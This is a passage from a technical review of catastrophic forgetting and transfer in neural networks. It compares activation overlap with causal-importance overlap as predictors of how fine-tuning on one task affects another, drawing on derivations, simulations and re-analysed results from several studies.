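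The same step on the new task (B) also affects the old task (A). If the neuron's activation on a task A prompt is a_A, changing its output weights by Δv changes what it writes to the residual stream on that prompt by a_A Δv. In the example, a neuron with an activation of 2 on task A adds 0.4 to a part of the residual stream it did not previously write to. Training on B can therefore disturb A through a neuron that neither task needed, and a causal-importance overlap would not count that neuron.

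Writing s for (v · δ) g′(z), the first-order change in task A's loss from this neuron is:

ΔL_A ≈ −η [a_A a_B (δ_A · δ_B) + s_A s_B (x_A · x_B)]

The first term requires the neuron to be active on both tasks, and the second requires both losses to be sensitive to it. If the total in the brackets is positive, training on B also helps A, and if it is negative, training on B causes forgetting of A. The sign depends on whether the tasks push in the same direction, and unsigned overlaps of either kind don't measure that.

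Graldi, Breccia and colleagues (2025), in *The Importance of Being Lazy*, found the same structure for a whole network. The rate of forgetting depends on the errors on both tasks and, in each layer, on the similarity of the activations multiplied by the similarity of the gradients. Forgetting therefore starts at a rate of zero if the model makes no errors on task A, but the first training steps may create errors that later steps enlarge.

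*Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu, 2020) proved a related limit for a network in which only the final layer trains. The change in the old task's outputs can't exceed an amount proportional to the overlap between the two tasks' features. Some overlap is therefore necessary for forgetting but not sufficient, because training again on the old task's own data gives complete overlap and no forgetting.

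A similar pattern appears in simulated electrical circuits. Ibrahim (2026), in *Sequential Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting in Differentiable Resistor Networks*, trained these circuits on two tasks in turn by adjusting how well each connection conducts. The current a connection carried on the first task had a correlation of 0.887 with how much training on the second task changed its conductance. Both tasks used the same inputs, so the connections active on one were probably active on the other.

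All of this is a first-step argument. It describes which way training starts to move the weights, and fine-tuning usually takes thousands of steps.

### The feature-reader model

Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, extended this kind of analysis to many features that share a layer. In their feature-reader model, fᵢ(x) is how strongly feature i is present in input x, and the feature vector φᵢ is the direction in which the layer represents it. A probe w, which stands in for the later layers, reads the layer and makes a prediction:

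ŷ(x) = w · Σᵢ fᵢ(x) φᵢ

Three quantities describe how a task uses the features:

| Quantity | Definition | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Co-activation, cᵢⱼ | Average of fᵢ fⱼ | How strongly features i and j are active together |
| Contribution, βᵢ | Average of y fᵢ | How well feature i predicts the right answer y |
| Alignment, γᵢ | w · φᵢ | How much the probe relies on feature i |

The loss is half the squared error, so its gradient with respect to φᵢ on one input is (ŷ − y) fᵢ w. Averaging over the new task's inputs gives the main theorem:

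average Δφᵢ = −η (Σⱼ γⱼ cᵢⱼ − βᵢ) w

The sum in brackets is what the probe currently predicts when feature i is active, and βᵢ is the value needed for the right answers. The feature vector moves along the probe until the two match.

In the best case for the old task, its features are never active on the new one. Their co-activations and contributions are then zero, so their vectors don't move. In the worst case, the two tasks share features but use them differently. Suppose a single feature is always active at strength 1 and has an alignment of 1 after the old task. If the new task uses the same probe, the bracket is 0 when the feature's new contribution is 1 (β = 1), 1 when the feature is uninformative (β = 0), and 2 when its contribution is reversed (β = −1).

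This example depends on the tasks sharing a probe. If the new task has its own probe w_B, the old probe w_A's reading of the feature changes only in proportion to w_A · w_B. The feature can then move without harming the old task if the probes are at right angles. This becomes harder with more probes, and Masip and colleagues found more forgetting when they added probes. In a language model, many later components read the same residual stream, so features probably have little room to move safely.

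### What the simulation found

Masip and colleagues tested the model on five regression tasks in sequence, with 80 features stored in 20 dimensions and five new probes for each task. Each feature was absent from 90% of inputs. They varied how many features the tasks shared and whether the shared features predicted the same answers. The last column below shows the average share of original performance lost on earlier tasks. The two overlap columns follow from how they built the tasks.

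| How the new task uses the old features | Activation overlap | Causal-importance overlap | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| They are inactive | None | None | Near 0 |
| They are active but uninformative | Complete | Low | 0.36 |
| They predict the opposite answer | Complete | High, unless signs must agree | 0.33 |
| They predict the same answer | Complete | High | 0.21 |

Activation overlap separates the first row from the other three but can't distinguish those three from each other. In the second row, the tasks need few of the same features, so an analyst who measured only causal-importance overlap would expect little interference, but forgetting is highest in that row.

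The first-step example ranked the conflicting case as worse than the uninformative one, whereas the simulation put them nearly level, in the opposite order. Masip and colleagues suggest that a conflicting task still needs the old features and so keeps them strong, while a task that gains nothing from them has no reason to preserve them. Their measure of how cleanly a layer represents a feature is its allocated capacity:

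capacity of i = (φᵢ · φᵢ)² / Σⱼ (φᵢ · φⱼ)²

A feature's capacity is 1 if its vector is at right angles to all the others. Two vectors of length 1 at an angle of 60° each have a capacity of 0.8. If one shrinks to half its length, its capacity falls to 0.5, because the other feature now interferes with it more.

Some of the measured forgetting involved no loss of information. When the tasks used the features in the same way, linear probing showed almost no forgetting, compared with 0.21 for the original probe. The second task had lengthened the feature vectors, which made the original probe's outputs too large. In the conflicting case, linear probing still showed a loss of 0.16, so the original probe's miscalibration could not explain all of the forgetting. As with the artificial-grammar models described earlier, a fall in the old task's score can greatly overstate the damage to the features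 behind it.

### Where the model's assumptions fail

The model assumes that the features are known in advance, are never negative and combine linearly. It also assumes that training can change each feature vector directly. In a real network, training changes weights that many features share, so disjoint features are less protected than they are in the model.

This is clearest in deep networks. Suppose the layer's features pass through two weight matrices, so that φᵢ = W₂W₁eᵢ, where eᵢ selects feature i. Training on task B changes W₂, which also moves any task A feature that overlaps with B's features after W₁, even if the two tasks share no features at the input. When Masip and colleagues added layers to their simulation, the model forgot old tasks even when the tasks shared no features, though forgetting was much worse when they did. Low activation overlap in one layer is therefore only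 weak evidence that a network with dozens of layers won't forget.

Weight decay also removes the protection, because it shrinks every weight slightly at each step, including those in inactive components. With a decay setting of 0.1, an unused weight shrinks by about 1% over 10,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.00001, and by 63% at a learning rate of 0.001. The effect is therefore minor in a short fine-tune with a low learning rate but could matter in a long one.

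Adaptive optimisers such as Adam change the size of the steps instead. Adam divides each gradient by a running estimate of its usual size, so its first step moves a weight about the same distance whether the gradient is 1 or 0.001. Updates are no longer proportional to activation, although a weight with a gradient of exactly zero still does not move. Masip and colleagues trained with Adam and still found almost no forgetting without shared features. In models with smooth activation functions, however, few activations are exactly zero, so Adam may move the weights of barely active neurons almost as far as those of strongly active ones.

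Long training is the most serious problem for a first-step argument. Graldi and colleagues varied how much an image classifier's internal features changed during training. Below a threshold, the features barely changed and the network forgot little, so the activations measured at the start remained a good guide. Above it, both feature change and forgetting rose sharply. Longer training pushed networks towards this greater feature change and forgetting. In Ibrahim's smallest circuits, increasing the training on each task from 300 steps to 3,000 raised forgetting from 0.205 to 0.779, while the circuits learned the new task much more completely.

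The kind of task similarity that causes the least forgetting can also change during training. In *Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup*, Lee, Goldt and Saxe (2021) trained two-layer networks to imitate one network and then another. They varied two kinds of similarity: which features the tasks depend on, and how the output combines them (the readout). Peak forgetting was lowest when the tasks had unrelated features and identical readouts, but by the end of training, forgetting was lowest when the tasks were identical. Learning an identical task caused some forgetting at first, but the network later recovered.

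Masip and colleagues also looked for their worst case in a small vision transformer trained on five pairs of image classes. The most important features for each task stayed active on later tasks, but their contributions changed and their vectors shrank. Rebuilding the classifier to match the altered features restored accuracy on the first task but barely improved it on the others. This fits the prediction that features are at risk when tasks share them but use them differently, though the evidence comes from one small network and depends on features identified by an auxiliary network.

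### Why forgetting can peak at intermediate similarity

These results help explain a pattern often called U-shaped, in which a model retains the old task best when the new one is either very similar or very different. Ramasesh and colleagues showed this in image classifiers by gradually blending the new task's images and labels with the old ones. Intermediate blends caused the most forgetting.

*Maslow's Hammer for Catastrophic Forgetting* (2022) explains the pattern in small networks as a trade-off between reusing neurons and activating new ones. The network can reuse its old neurons with little change for a very similar task and activate others for a very different one. A task in between activates the old neurons but requires them to do something different.

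Hiratani (2024), in *Disentangling and mitigating the impact of task similarity for continual learning*, derived exact formulas for a linear network that learns two tasks. Let ρₐ be the similarity of the tasks' input features and ρᵦ the similarity of their readouts:

transfer to the new task = ρₐ(2ρᵦ − ρₐ)

retention of the old task = 1 − ρₐ²(ρₐ² − 2ρₐρᵦ + 1)

A retention of 1 means the network forgets nothing, 0 means it does no better on the old task than before any training, and a negative value means it does worse than that.

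| Feature similarity | Retention, readout similarity 0 | Retention, readout similarity 0.5 | Retention, readout similarity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

Only the last column is U-shaped, and its dip is shallow. By this formula, retention recovers at high feature similarity only if readout similarity is above about 0.94. Below that, sharing more features always means more forgetting. But if both similarities rise together, retention falls to 0.75 when they reach 0.71 and then returns to 1. Ramasesh and colleagues blended images and labels at the same time, which changes both similarities and may explain why they saw such a clear peak in forgetting.

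When the features are identical, the retention formula reduces to 2ρᵦ − 1, a straight line with no U-shape. Similarly, in Ibrahim's circuits, which received the same inputs on both tasks, forgetting rose steadily as the new task's answers moved from matching the old ones to reversing them. In the feature-reader simulation, by contrast, reversed and uninformative features did similar damage. A likely reason is that Ibrahim's tasks shared one output, whereas each simulated task had its own probes, which could reverse an answer without reversing the features. Language models use the same output weights for every task, so direct conflict may harm them more than the simulation suggests.

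Other studies also find the peak in forgetting only under some conditions. *The Joint Effect of Task Similarity and Overparameterization on Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) derives it only for models with far more parameters than the tasks require. *A Dynamical Theory of LoRA in Continual Learning* (2026) reports a peak in one training regime, but in another, forgetting falls steadily as similarity increases. In *Formalizing Forgetting* (2026), forgetting rose steadily as the new task shared fewer classes with the old one.

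Judging similarity from the tasks' descriptions can also give the wrong forecast. Ramasesh and colleagues first trained classifiers on either two animals or two objects, and found less forgetting when the second task came from the same group. They then trained a classifier on two animals and two objects together. This time, a second task about animals damaged the animal classes more than the object classes, and a second task about objects did the reverse. Only the later classifier had a reason to represent animals and objects differently, so a new task from one group interfered less with the other. The same two tasks can therefore overlap strongly in one pretrained model and weakly in another, so an analyst has to measure the overlap in the model that will be fine-tuned.

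## How well each overlap has predicted transfer and forgetting

In language models, activation overlap has predicted moderately well whether a prompt trained for one task will work on another. A related measure, the similarity between new and existing representations, correctly ranked four conditions by how much forgetting they later caused. One study links causal-importance overlap to gains on another task, but a second links it to losses and measured the overlap only after fine-tuning.

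### Moving prompts between tasks

Su and colleagues tested whether their overlapping rate, which compares the MLP neurons that two soft prompts activate, predicts how well prompts transfer between tasks. They trained a prompt for each task and used it, unchanged, on every other task. For each target task, they ranked the other tasks' prompts by overlap with the target's own prompt and by performance on the target. The rank correlation between the two orders is 1 if they match exactly and 0 if they are unrelated.

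They also tried simpler measures that compare only the numbers in the prompts themselves:

| Predictor | RoBERTa-large, 13 tasks | T5-XXL, 17 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron overlap, top three layers | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| Neuron overlap, all layers | 0.46 | 0.32 |
| Neuron overlap, bottom three layers | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| Cosine between prompts, averaged over pairs of tokens | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| Cosine between whole prompts | 0.25 | 0.32 |
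| Distance between whole prompts | 0.23 | 0.13 |

Overlap in the top layers predicted transfer best in both models, but it beat the best prompt comparison by only 0.03 to 0.05. The choice of layers made a larger difference. The method needs a trained prompt for the target task, so it is more useful for explaining transfer than for avoiding training.

The correlations behind these averages varied widely between targets. In RoBERTa-large, the correlation was 0.71 for sentiment tasks and 0.14 for ethical judgements. In T5-XXL, it was 0.55 for question answering and 0.11 for summarisation.

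Prompts usually worked on other tasks of the same type, but on tasks of different types they often did no better than random prompts. Overlap was also higher within types, averaging 28.2% in RoBERTa-large, compared with 21.4% between types. Part of the correlation between overlap and transfer may therefore come from task type, which an analyst could identify from the task descriptions. Different answer words don't seem to explain the poor transfer between types, because transfer generally didn't improve when Su and colleagues replaced every task's labels with the same set of numbers.

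Overlap predicted less well in larger models. The correlation was 0.53 in the smallest T5 model tested, 0.49 in the next and 0.37 in T5-XXL. Su and colleagues suggest that larger models have more redundant neurons, so two prompts can have similar effects through different neurons. In T5-XXL, they counted a neuron as active for a task only if three prompts trained from different random starting points all activated it. This raised the correlation to 0.46. The improvement fits their explanation, but combining three training runs would also remove ordinary noise.

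These results concern transfer with the model's weights unchanged, so they show whether the model responds to two prompts in similar ways but can't show whether training on one task would damage performance on another.

### Keeping only the neurons that predict the answer

Many neurons that two prompts activate have little to do with either task. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2022), in *Finding Skill Neurons in Pre-trained Transformer-based Language Models*, removed many of these neurons by testing how well each one's activation predicts the right label. They trained soft prompts for seven classification tasks in RoBERTa-base and scored each neuron as follows:

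1. Average the neuron's activation at one soft-prompt token over the training examples.
2. On new examples, predict one label if the activation is above that average and the other label if it is below.
3. Take the share of correct predictions, or one minus that share if it is higher.

The last step treats a neuron that is right 20% of the time as equally informative as one that is right 80% of the time, since reversing the first neuron's predictions would make it right 80% of the time. The researchers kept the best prompt token from each of five training runs and averaged the results. On SST-2, a set of film reviews labelled positive or negative, the best single neuron was 91.6% accurate, almost as accurate as the full model with a trained prompt (91.8%).

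Recalculating the overlapping rate using only the top 20% of neurons for the target task raised its average rank correlation with prompt transfer from 0.53 to 0.71.

Wang, Wen and colleagues added random noise to these neurons' activations to check whether the neurons affect the answer. Disturbing the most predictive neurons lowered accuracy much more than disturbing randomly chosen ones, so many of them probably influence the answer. The filtered measure therefore falls between activation overlap and causal-importance overlap. Its success suggests that dropping neurons unrelated to the answer improves a forecast, but the researchers did not compare the measure with one that selects neurons by their causal effect.

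The neuron orders from different random choices of label words had an average correlation of 0.87, so shared answer words are unlikely to explain the result. The choice of tasks is a greater concern, because seven tasks give only 42 pairs, counting each direction separately, and two of the tasks are very similar. One separates business news from sports news, and the other separates companies from athletes. On a different set of 13 tasks, Su and colleagues got a correlation of 0.65 in the same model without the filter, which is 0.12 above the unfiltered result here. Using different tasks can therefore change the correlation about two-thirds as much as adding the filter does.

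### Similarity before training and forgetting afterwards

The clearest prediction of forgetting comes from Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. They taught a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model invented facts about which country a place is in, then tested whether it retained facts about real places.

Some invented places had names built from real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random identifiers. In two intermediate sets, pieces of an identifier replaced one or two tokens of each invented name. Before fine-tuning, Kaplan and colleagues measured the average cosine similarity between the model's representations of the new names and those of real cities. Forgetting is the drop, in percentage points, from the model's best accuracy on the real facts during training.

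| Names of the invented places | Similarity to real cities before training | Forgetting after 10,000 new facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Name-like, two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| Name-like, one token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Fully name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 |

Similarity put all four conditions in the right order. A random ordering would be correct one time in 24, so this evidence is only suggestive. The difference between the two extremes is better supported because it held at every scale tested. With a million new facts, name-like places caused 39 points of forgetting and random identifiers caused no more than 4, although the model learned all the new facts in both cases.

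This measure differs from activation overlap as defined at the start because it compares whole representations rather than lists of active components, and new names with old ones within a single task. It still relates to the first factor in the one-neuron formula above, because two inputs with similar representations tend to activate the same neurons.

Kaplan and colleagues make a similar argument for stored facts. They treat the model's representation of each place as a key for looking up its country. If ρⱼₕ is the similarity between the keys of a new fact j and an old fact h, then learning j changes the logits for h by:

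change in an answer's logit = learning rate × effect of the new fact on that answer × ρⱼₕ

The total interference from M new facts then depends on:

Sₕ = Σⱼ ρⱼₕ² = M × (average of ρⱼₕ²)

Forgetting should become more likely as Sₕ or the learning rate rises, and less likely the more strongly the model originally favoured the right answer.

Inserting the reported cosines directly into this formula wrongly predicts more forgetting from the random identifiers than from the name-like places. For a million identifiers, an average cosine of 0.45 gives an Sₕ of at least 1,000,000 × 0.45², or about 200,000. For 10,000 name-like places, Sₕ can't exceed 10,000, because no cosine is above 1. But the identifiers caused at most 4 points of forgetting, compared with 10.3 from the names. One likely reason for the wrong prediction is that a component common to almost all text inflates the cosines, much as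 a few constant activations can inflate a cosine between tasks. Subtracting the average representation before computing the cosines would test this.

The amount of forgetting also depends on how the model is trained. In a separate experiment with real facts, ordinary fine-tuning lowered accuracy on facts outside the training set by about 15 points. Adding a penalty for moving away from the output probabilities of an earlier copy of the model reduced the drop to about 2 points, and the model still learned nearly as many new facts. The data and the starting model were the same, so any overlap measured beforehand would have been the same. A forecast based on overlap therefore applies only to a particular training method.

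### Choosing which important neurons to train

Leng and Xiong (2024), in *Towards Understanding Multi-Task Learning (Generalization) of LLMs*, varied overlap directly by controlling which neurons fine-tuning could change. They scored each MLP neuron in Llama-2-7B with the same kind of gradient estimate as attribution patching, using zero as the replacement activation and ignoring the sign. The highest-scoring neurons tend to be ones the tasks need, since disabling the top 10% for each task reduced average accuracy on six classification tasks from 87.7% to 76.0%, compared with 84.8% after disabling random neurons.

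Leng and Xiong then trained increasing shares of the neurons on three tasks and tested the model on three others. As the lists grew, they overlapped more, and performance on most of the new tasks improved. But longer lists overlap more by chance and also let training change more weights, so this doesn't show that overlap caused the improvement.

They therefore ran a second test that kept the number of trained neurons fixed and varied only how many of them were on the test tasks' list. The scores below are for training 10% of the neurons. Classification scores are accuracy, and generation scores measure how much of the wording matches a reference answer.

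| Training tasks | Test tasks | 10% overlap | 50% overlap | 100% overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | Classification | 80.2 | 81.5 | 82.2 |
| Generation | Generation | 31.6 | 32.7 | 33.1 |
| Generation | Classification | 78.2 | 79.0 | 79.5 |

Performance rose with overlap in all three combinations, and also did so when they trained 30% or 50% of the neurons, apart from one tie. However, raising the overlap from 10% to 100% added only 1.3 to 2.8 points. Accuracy on the three classification test tasks averaged 52.4% before any training, so most of the improvement had already occurred at 10% overlap. Much of that improvement may come from learning the format of a classification answer.

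The experiment shows that training neurons important to a target task helps that task slightly more than training other neurons does, even when the examples come from different tasks. It doesn't show whether tasks transfer better when their lists of important neurons naturally overlap, which is the question an analyst usually asks.

Training on classification didn't improve generation at all, although the overlap between the two sets of lists rose from 12.9% to 83.5% as Leng and Xiong increased the share of trained neurons from 10% to 70%. Training on generation did improve classification, with almost the same overlaps (11.8% to 81.8%). Since the overlap was nearly the same in both directions, it can't explain why transfer worked in only one.

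Their strongest correlations, from 0.79 to 0.97, use a different predictor, the similarity between the weights of the two tasks' neurons after training. Each correlation is based on only six trained models. The predictor can't replace a trial fine-tune because it can only be measured after training.

Leng and Xiong also used the lists to reduce forgetting. They trained Llama-2-7B on eight tasks in sequence and updated only the current task's important neurons each time. Average final accuracy was 70.0%, compared with 34.6% when they updated all the weights. This shows that restricting training can protect earlier tasks, but some of the benefit may come simply from changing fewer weights. Updating the same number of randomly chosen neurons would show how much the choice of neurons adds.

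### Overlap and loss in four fine-tuned models

Li, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, compared causal-importance overlap with performance after ordinary fine-tuning. They trained all the weights of four models on six datasets: Yelp and SST-2 for sentiment, SQuAD and CoQA for question answering, and KDE4 and Tatoeba for English-to-French translation. They used edge attribution patching to find the 400 most important edges for each task.

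Their results for GPT-2 small include these pairs:

| Fine-tuned on | Tested on | Overlap | Change in performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| KDE4 (translation) | Tatoeba (translation) | 47% | +206% |
| Yelp (sentiment) | SST-2 (sentiment) | 45% | +47% |
| SST-2 (sentiment) | KDE4 (translation) | 42% | −71% |
| KDE4 (translation) | SST-2 (sentiment) | 42% | −7% |
| SQuAD (question answering) | Yelp (sentiment) | 34% | −84% |

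Li and colleagues report the changes for tasks of different types without plus or minus signs. They describe these changes as generally losses, so the last three rows and the calculations below treat them all as losses.

The second and third rows have nearly the same overlap, 45% and 42%, but one task improves by 47% and the other loses 71%. The third and fourth rows have the same rounded overlap but very different losses. Overlap alone therefore doesn't predict the direction of the change in these rows, or reliably predict its size.

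These percentages appear to be shares of the 400 edges on each list rather than Jaccard indices. An overlap of 45.25% would be 181 shared edges, or a Jaccard index of 181/619 = 0.29. Two lists of 400 edges drawn at random from GPT-2 small's 32,491 would share about five, so every overlap in the table is far above chance.

The changes are relative to each model's original score, so a large percentage loss could be small in absolute terms if the original score was low. For example, GPT-2 small's score on SQuAD rose by 535% when it trained on that dataset, so its original score was less than a sixth of the final one.

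### When Li and colleagues measured the overlap

Li and colleagues identified the important components after fine-tuning, so their overlap isn't a forecast. Training may have created some of that overlap, for example by making the model process both tasks through the same edges.

The measured overlap also depends on which task the model was trained on. In GPT-2 small, Yelp and SST-2 have an overlap of 45.25% after training on Yelp, but 37.25% after training on SST-2. Two fixed lists of 400 edges would have the same overlap in either direction, so the difference suggests that the lists came from different fine-tuned models. To turn the experiment into a forecast, an analyst would have to make both lists from the pretrained model before training began.

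### Checking the correlation

Li and colleagues report a positive correlation between overlap and the size of losses on tasks of a different type in all four models, including 0.5 in GPT-2 small. The values in their table don't consistently support this. Each correlation below comes from the 24 pairs of different types, and the two middle columns give the average overlap. Same-type pairs exclude comparisons of a dataset with itself.

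| Model | Pairs of the same type | Pairs of different types | Correlation between overlap and loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 42% | 36% | −0.06 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 34% | 28% | 0.26 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 37% | 34% | 0.55 |
| Llama-2-7B | 30% | 22% | −0.28 |

Only the Qwen model shows a clear positive relationship. Rank correlations are also slightly negative in GPT-2 small and Llama-2-7B. If some of the unsigned figures are gains rather than losses, that could partly explain the disagreement with the reported correlations.

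For some pairs of tasks in Llama-2-7B, overlap was a poor predictor of how training on one task would affect the other. SQuAD and Tatoeba shared only 3.5% of their edges, but training on SQuAD changed performance on Tatoeba by 88%. Yelp and SQuAD shared 44.5%, but training on Yelp changed performance on SQuAD by 0.6%. SST-2 and Yelp, which are the same type of task, had an overlap of 8%, and training on SST-2 improved performance on Yelp by 89%.

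In Llama-3.2-1B, the training dataset explains the losses much better than overlap does. Fine-tuning on sentiment lowered performance on the other types of task by 53 to 99%, while fine-tuning on question answering or translation lowered it by 2 to 29%. Yet the average overlap was almost the same in the two groups, at 29% and 28%. A model trained to answer with a single label may stop producing longer answers, whatever components the tasks share. This would also fit Leng and Xiong's finding that training on classification did not improve generation.

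The method for finding the edges adds further uncertainty. Li and colleagues corrupted sentiment prompts by masking a few emotional words, question-answering prompts by masking the answer in the passage, and translation prompts by masking the whole English sentence. Tasks of the same type therefore had the same kind of corruption, which could have raised their overlap. As a check, they patched corrupted activations into the 400 selected edges, which lowered performance by 79 to 86%, compared with 44 to 67% for 400 random edges. The selected edges clearly matter more than random ones, but the test is not very specific, because patching random edges also lowers performance substantially.

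Li and colleagues also compared each layer's importance with how much its attention patterns changed during training. Importance was concentrated in a few layers, while the changes were spread more evenly. The layers that changed most were often not the most important.

### Freezing the shared components

To test whether the shared components caused the losses, which correlations can't show, Li and colleagues froze the components important to both tasks and fine-tuned the rest of the model on the first task. They then compared performance on the second task with performance after ordinary fine-tuning.

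| Fine-tuned on | Tested on | Improvement in Llama-3.2-1B | Improvement in Qwen2-0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Question answering | 4% | 44% |
| Question answering | Translation | 46% | 84% |
| Sentiment | Translation | 8% | 78% |
| Sentiment | Question answering | 42% | 84% |
| Translation | Sentiment | Not reported | 2% |

Performance improved in all nine cases, which is better evidence for a causal role than the correlations. But freezing almost any large part of a model limits how much training can change it. Li and colleagues don't report what happens when random components are frozen instead, or how well the model still learned the first task. Both results are needed to tell whether the shared components are special and whether protecting them is worth any loss in learning that task.

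The percentages may also overstate the recovery. If ordinary fine-tuning left a task with 12% of its original score, a 78% improvement would bring it to only 21%.

### Transfer through unused neurons

Fast transfer doesn't always come from neurons that the first task relied on. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, trained small networks to add numbers and return the remainder after division by 31. They changed how strongly training adjusted each neuron, which produced networks that used the same method of calculation but spread it over different numbers of neurons. In the first hidden layer, one kind of network relied on the equivalent of about 154 of the 256 neurons and the other on about 254.

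Sager and colleagues then trained both kinds of network on subtraction, which can use the same features in a new combination. The more concentrated networks learned it about twice as fast, largely by using neurons they had barely used for addition.

About 84 neurons in the concentrated networks had very small output weights, so they had little effect on addition. They resemble the neuron in the earlier example whose output weights were zero until the first training step changed them. A list of components important to addition would tend to omit them, and someone making a comparison after training could then mistake their recruitment for a completely new mechanism. In this case the features were reused, but many of the neurons were not. These networks are tiny, however, and large pretrained models may have fewer nearly unused neurons.

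### Comparing the two kinds of predictor

The studies differ in almost everything that would matter for choosing between the two overlaps:

| Study | Predictor | When measured | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Su and colleagues | Neurons active under both prompts | After prompt training, with the model unchanged | Prompt transfer | Rank correlation 0.50 and 0.37 |
| Wang, Wen and colleagues | The same, using neurons that predict the label | After prompt training, with the model unchanged | Prompt transfer | Rank correlation 0.71 |
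| Kaplan and colleagues | Similarity of representations | Before fine-tuning | Forgetting of known facts | Four conditions in the right order |
| Leng and Xiong | Trained neurons that are important to the test tasks | Set by the choice of neurons to train | Score on the test tasks | Gain of 1.3 to 2.8 points |
| Li and colleagues | Important edges in common | After fine-tuning | Loss on tasks of a different type | Correlations from −0.28 to 0.55 |

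None of these studies measured activation overlap and causal-importance overlap on the same pairs of tasks, so the higher numbers for activation overlap don't show that it is the better predictor. Predicting whether a prompt will work in an unchanged model may be easier than predicting the effects of retraining all its weights.

In an early parallel from image models, *Deep Model Transferability from Attribution Maps* (2019), Song, Chen and colleagues tried to predict transfer between vision tasks without training every combination. An earlier project, Taskonomy, had done that training for 20 tasks, using thousands of GPU hours. Song and colleagues gave about 1,000 unlabelled images to each task's trained model, used gradients to map which pixels most affected its internal representation, and compared the models' maps by cosine similarity. This took about 20 GPU hours and produced task relationships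 that closely resembled Taskonomy's.

Song and colleagues compare maps of which parts of an image matter to a model's representation, and describe an alternative by Dwivedi and Roig that compares the representations themselves. These methods correspond loosely to causal-importance overlap and activation overlap, respectively. However, the maps show which parts of the image matter, not which parts of the model, and they measure importance to the representation rather than to the final answer. A result in favour of either method would therefore not settle which overlap is the better predictor for components of a language model.

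A direct test in a language model would build both lists from the pretrained model, give them equal lengths within each layer, and compare both with the same signed gains and losses after fine-tuning. It would also need many tasks. With 24 independent pairs, a measured correlation of 0.5 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.12 to 0.75, which is too wide to separate most of the results above. The real uncertainty is greater because the pairs share tasks. A dataset that is unusually damaging to train on affects every pair in which the model trains on it.

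Both overlaps should also predict better than the much simpler rule that fine-tuning helps tasks of the same type and harms the rest. In the four models that Li and colleagues studied, fine-tuning on one dataset improved performance on the other dataset of the same type in 23 of 24 cases. The rule would have predicted those 23 gains without anyone looking inside the model.
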